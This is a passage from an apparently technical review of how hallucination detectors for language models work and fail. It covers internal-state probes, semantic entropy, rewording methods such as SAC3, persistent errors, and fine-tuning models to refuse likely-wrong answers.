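Even with these changes, the two studies would cover different models and relations. The most direct comparison would be to run the layer-curve classifier on associated errors. If these errors pass through the same extraction step as right answers, the two sets of curves should look similar, and the classifier's accuracy should fall well below 88%.

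### Training a probe on the model's own errors

Many teams train probes on generic data, in which someone has written a right and a wrong answer to each question. The model reads both answers, and the probe learns to distinguish the hidden states they produce. But the model may never have given that wrong answer itself, and it may not know the right one.

Simhi and colleagues argue for training probes on each model's own errors instead. For each model, they trained one probe on the model's own right answers and known-fact errors, and another on reference answers and plausible wrong answers written by Mistral. They tested both on separating right answers from errors about facts the model knew. The probe trained on the model's own answers was more accurate for all three models.

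A model-specific probe could also predict errors well from the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered. Generic probes did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, even though they read the state after the answer. This fits the idea that a generic probe learns how the model represents false statements, while a model-specific probe can learn which questions the model will get wrong.

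Different models also need different training data because they make different errors. Among facts that both models in a pair knew, the Jaccard similarity between their sets of errors was only 0.1 to 0.36. If the two sets were the same size, the models would share 18% to 53% of their errors.

The prompt changes that Simhi and colleagues used to cause errors also produced different sets of errors, but this mattered less for detection. A probe trained on errors that followed other wrong answers scored about 5 percentage points lower on average when tested on errors caused by the student story.

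Identifying the cause of an error is harder than detecting the error. Probes that classified answers as correct, wrong about a known fact or wrong about an unknown fact were 60–70% accurate when wrong answers preceded the question and about 50% accurate with the other prompts. Guessing would give 33%. A probe trained this way could suggest whether a model needs another prompt or an outside source, but it would often be wrong.

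Cheang and colleagues also trained their probes on each model's own answers and reached only 0.69 on associated errors, so model-specific training doesn't remove the difficulty of detecting them.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Detectors that compare repeated answers need no access to the model's internals. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed the best-known measure, semantic entropy. The method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy over these groups instead of over tokens. "Mathematics" and "He worked in mathematics" belong to the same group, so a change of phrasing doesn't count as disagreement. The entropy is 0 if ten answers all have the same meaning, and log 5 ≈ 1.6 if they divide evenly among five meanings.

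Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for errors that are "arbitrary and incorrect", which they call confabulations. It should catch guesses well but miss errors that the model repeats. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the work (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The research group's blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (OATML, 2024), adds that people now call almost every kind of error a hallucination, and that there is no reason to expect all these errors to share one mechanism.

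Consistent mistakes are fairly common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) took ten answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each question in SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so their semantic entropy was zero.

The share of errors with one strongly preferred wrong answer is probably larger than 12%. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 90%, the chance of getting it ten times in a row is

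0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

so about two thirds of such errors would include at least one different reply. Their entropy would still be low, and many right answers would have similar scores.

The study's remedy is to fine-tune the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, which could reveal guesses that ordinary sampling misses. This seems less promising for errors such as naming J.K. Rowling as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, where the model had little uncertainty.

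### Rewording the question and asking another model

If a question's wording causes an error, repeating the question can produce the same wrong answer every time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023; not the team that studied knowledge overshadowing) therefore compared answers across rewordings in *SAC3*. In their example, a model says each time that 3691 isn't a prime number, giving false divisors such as 7 and 13. When asked whether 3691's only factors are itself and one, the model correctly says yes.

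SAC3 asks a language model to write k equivalent questions and samples n answers to each. It then compares every new question and answer with the original pair. Comparing the pairs matters because "no" to one question can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score is

Z = (1 / (n · k)) · Σ C, summed over all n · k comparisons

where C is 0 if the two pairs have the same meaning and 1 if they don't. The full method also puts the original and reworded questions to a second model and adds its disagreements to the score.

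On two sets of open-ended questions, SAC3 reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.77, compared with about 0.74 and 0.71 for repeating the original question. It scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of yes-or-no questions, but these results are weaker evidence. In the set about prime numbers, every number is prime and every wrong answer is "no", so a detector that flagged every "no" would be perfect. Testing whether a number is prime also depends more on calculation than on recalling a stored fact.

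In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a larger change to the question by breaking it into smaller ones. They used 1,433 questions that require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. A model answered each question directly, then worked through a checked list of smaller questions that should lead to the same answer. If the two answers differed, their detector replaced the direct answer with "I don't know".

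They tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. Across six question sets, the detector's AUROC for GPT-5.1 ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 when the model received all the smaller questions at once. The detector usually did better than asking the model whether it was sure of its answer, but not on CRAG, one of the harder sets, where GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways.

The published figures show roughly how often this happened. For a detector that only says yes or no, AUROC is the average of the share of errors flagged and the share of right answers accepted. On CRAG, GPT-5.1's right answers agreed 12.4 times as often as they disagreed, so the detector accepted 12.4 / 13.4 ≈ 92.5% of them. With an AUROC of 0.67, the share of errors it flagged was

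2 × 0.67 − 0.925 ≈ 41%

and in the other 59% the model gave the same wrong answer twice. The same calculation for the other sets puts the share of repeated errors between about 32% and 68%. These questions need several facts, so the figures may not apply to simple recall, but they show that persistent errors aren't confined to small models.

Madhwal and colleagues also report that for Gemini-2.5-Pro on one set, right answers agreed 50 times as often as they disagreed, so the detector would reject few right answers. The ratio doesn't measure how many wrong answers agree, so it isn't the chance that a consistent answer is right.

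Combining signals helped detect some of the persistent errors. On CRAG, flagging an answer if the two versions disagreed or if GPT-5.1's output expressed uncertainty raised the AUROC to 0.81, from at most 0.74 with either test alone.

A second model offers a more independent check. Simhi and colleagues found little overlap between models' errors, which suggests that another model would often expose a known-fact error if it knows the fact. But models learn from much of the same text, so two models could share a strong association, such as the one between *The Lion King* and Elton John.

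### Errors that survive rewording

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) retested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They asked the model each question in up to 30 wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. The methods received only the original question.

Kim and colleagues divided the wrong answers into three groups. An error is correctable if any version of the question produces the right answer. If none does, but the model expresses uncertainty in response to at least one version, the case counts as uncertainty rather than hallucination. The remaining errors are persistent. They call these confabulations, which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

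With instructions only to answer, 36% of the cases were persistent and 62% were correctable. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" reduced the persistent share to 4% and raised the uncertain share from 2% to 32%. The table shows the average share of each group that seven uncertainty-based detectors missed.

| | Persistent | Correctable | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
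| "I don't know" also allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors were best at flagging cases in which the model could express its own uncertainty. They missed about half of the persistent errors that remained when it could say "I don't know". This result is the closest to a test on confident errors, but it is imprecise because those errors made up only 4% of the cases and the miss rate varied widely between detectors (a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points). Miss rates also don't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would get a perfect score.

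Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal states detected persistent errors best. This seems to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' results, but a persistent error isn't necessarily an associated one. A model of this size will also keep getting a question wrong if it never learned the answer, and Cheang and colleagues found that such guesses can be detected well from internal states. Persistent errors probably include many of these guesses, as well as some errors caused by strong wrong associations.

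The correctable group may also include guesses. For the typical question in this group, Gemma answered correctly under only 17% of the 30 wordings (about five) and Llama under 13% (about four). Kim and colleagues say that one right answer shows the knowledge is accessible, but a lucky guess can meet that standard even more easily with 30 wordings than it can meet Sok and colleagues' standard of one right answer in 16.

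### What gets past a detector

A detector that works much better on one kind of error changes the mix of errors that users see. In Cheang and colleagues' data on the most popular people, 100 answers from Llama included 52 right answers, 34 unassociated errors and 14 associated ones. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the unassociated errors and 20% of the associated ones. The number of errors left is

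34 × 0.10 + 14 × 0.80 = 3.4 + 11.2 = 14.6

The detector has removed about 70% of the errors, but associated errors now make up about 77% (11.2 / 14.6) of those that remain, up from 29%.

If the detector also rejects 10% of the right answers, users see 46.8 right answers and 14.6 wrong ones. The error rate falls from 48% to 24%, but the model's confidence and consistency give little warning of most of the remaining errors.

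The catch rates are plausible assumptions. Cheang and colleagues' detector caught 87% of unassociated errors while rejecting 7.5% of right answers. At the highest threshold they report, it caught 43% of associated errors but rejected 23% of right answers, so limiting those rejections to 10% would lower the catch rate further. Even if the detector caught 40% of associated errors, they would make up 71% of the errors it missed.

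### Teaching the model to refuse

Another approach is to fine-tune the model to decline questions it would get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to keep giving 1,000 right answers and to refuse 1,000 questions it had answered wrongly. They did this separately for the two kinds of error and tested each version on 200 new examples per group.

| Errors used in training | Unassociated errors refused | Associated errors refused |
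|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The model trained on unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Its refusal rate for associated errors was almost the same, so it had not learned to distinguish those errors from correct answers. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate by only 5 points. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states, which vary with each person and don't share a pattern that the model can use to learn when to refuse.

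If we apply the first row's refusal rates to the same 100 answers about popular people, errors fall from 48 to about 16, but right answers also fall, from 52 to about 37. These figures are rough because the refusal test wasn't limited to popular people, and the model might refuse fewer right answers about people it knows well. Still, they show why a high refusal rate on errors is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on right answers.

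### When to use thinking, rewording or an outside source

Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that more thinking is most useful when the model has probably stored the fact but failed to recall it. It is reasonable to try more thinking when the model gives no answer about a well-known subject, or when a question asks for a familiar fact in reverse. It is less promising when a reasoning model keeps giving the same wrong answer, as GPT-5.1 often did in Madhwal and colleagues' tests.

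Breaking a question into steps mainly helped the smaller models in that study, raising accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in models of 72 billion parameters or fewer. In GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the change ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 5. When the direct and step-by-step answers from these three models disagreed, both were wrong in 67% of the cases the team analysed. Disagreement is therefore a reason to check the answer rather than adopt the step-by-step one.

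Rewording a prompt is an easy way to test whether an error depends on it. Simhi and colleagues found that asking for factual answers helped with errors on known facts but hardly at all with errors on unknown ones. In Kim and colleagues' tests, uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the correctable errors they flagged, compared with 2–4% of the persistent ones. In both studies, almost any change would probably have produced some of the difference.

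Choosing among the answers to a reworded question is harder than producing them. If only five of 30 wordings give the right answer, a majority vote will usually select a wrong one unless the wrong answers vary widely. The user then knows that something is wrong but still needs a way to identify the right answer.

An outside source is the best choice when the answers differ or when the model probably never stored the fact. It is also needed when a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the model's answer is confident and consistent, because a strong wrong association can produce such an answer. Kim and colleagues recommend trying other wordings first, which makes sense for researchers who want to know the cause of an error. But someone who only needs the right answer can't rule out a wrong association just because the answers agree across wordings.

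Supplying external knowledge helps only if the source contains the missing fact. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the three methods that added external knowledge corrected only about 20% of persistent errors, though the other methods corrected almost none. One of the three, DRAG, takes its evidence from a large language model, which may have the same gap or wrong association as the model being corrected.
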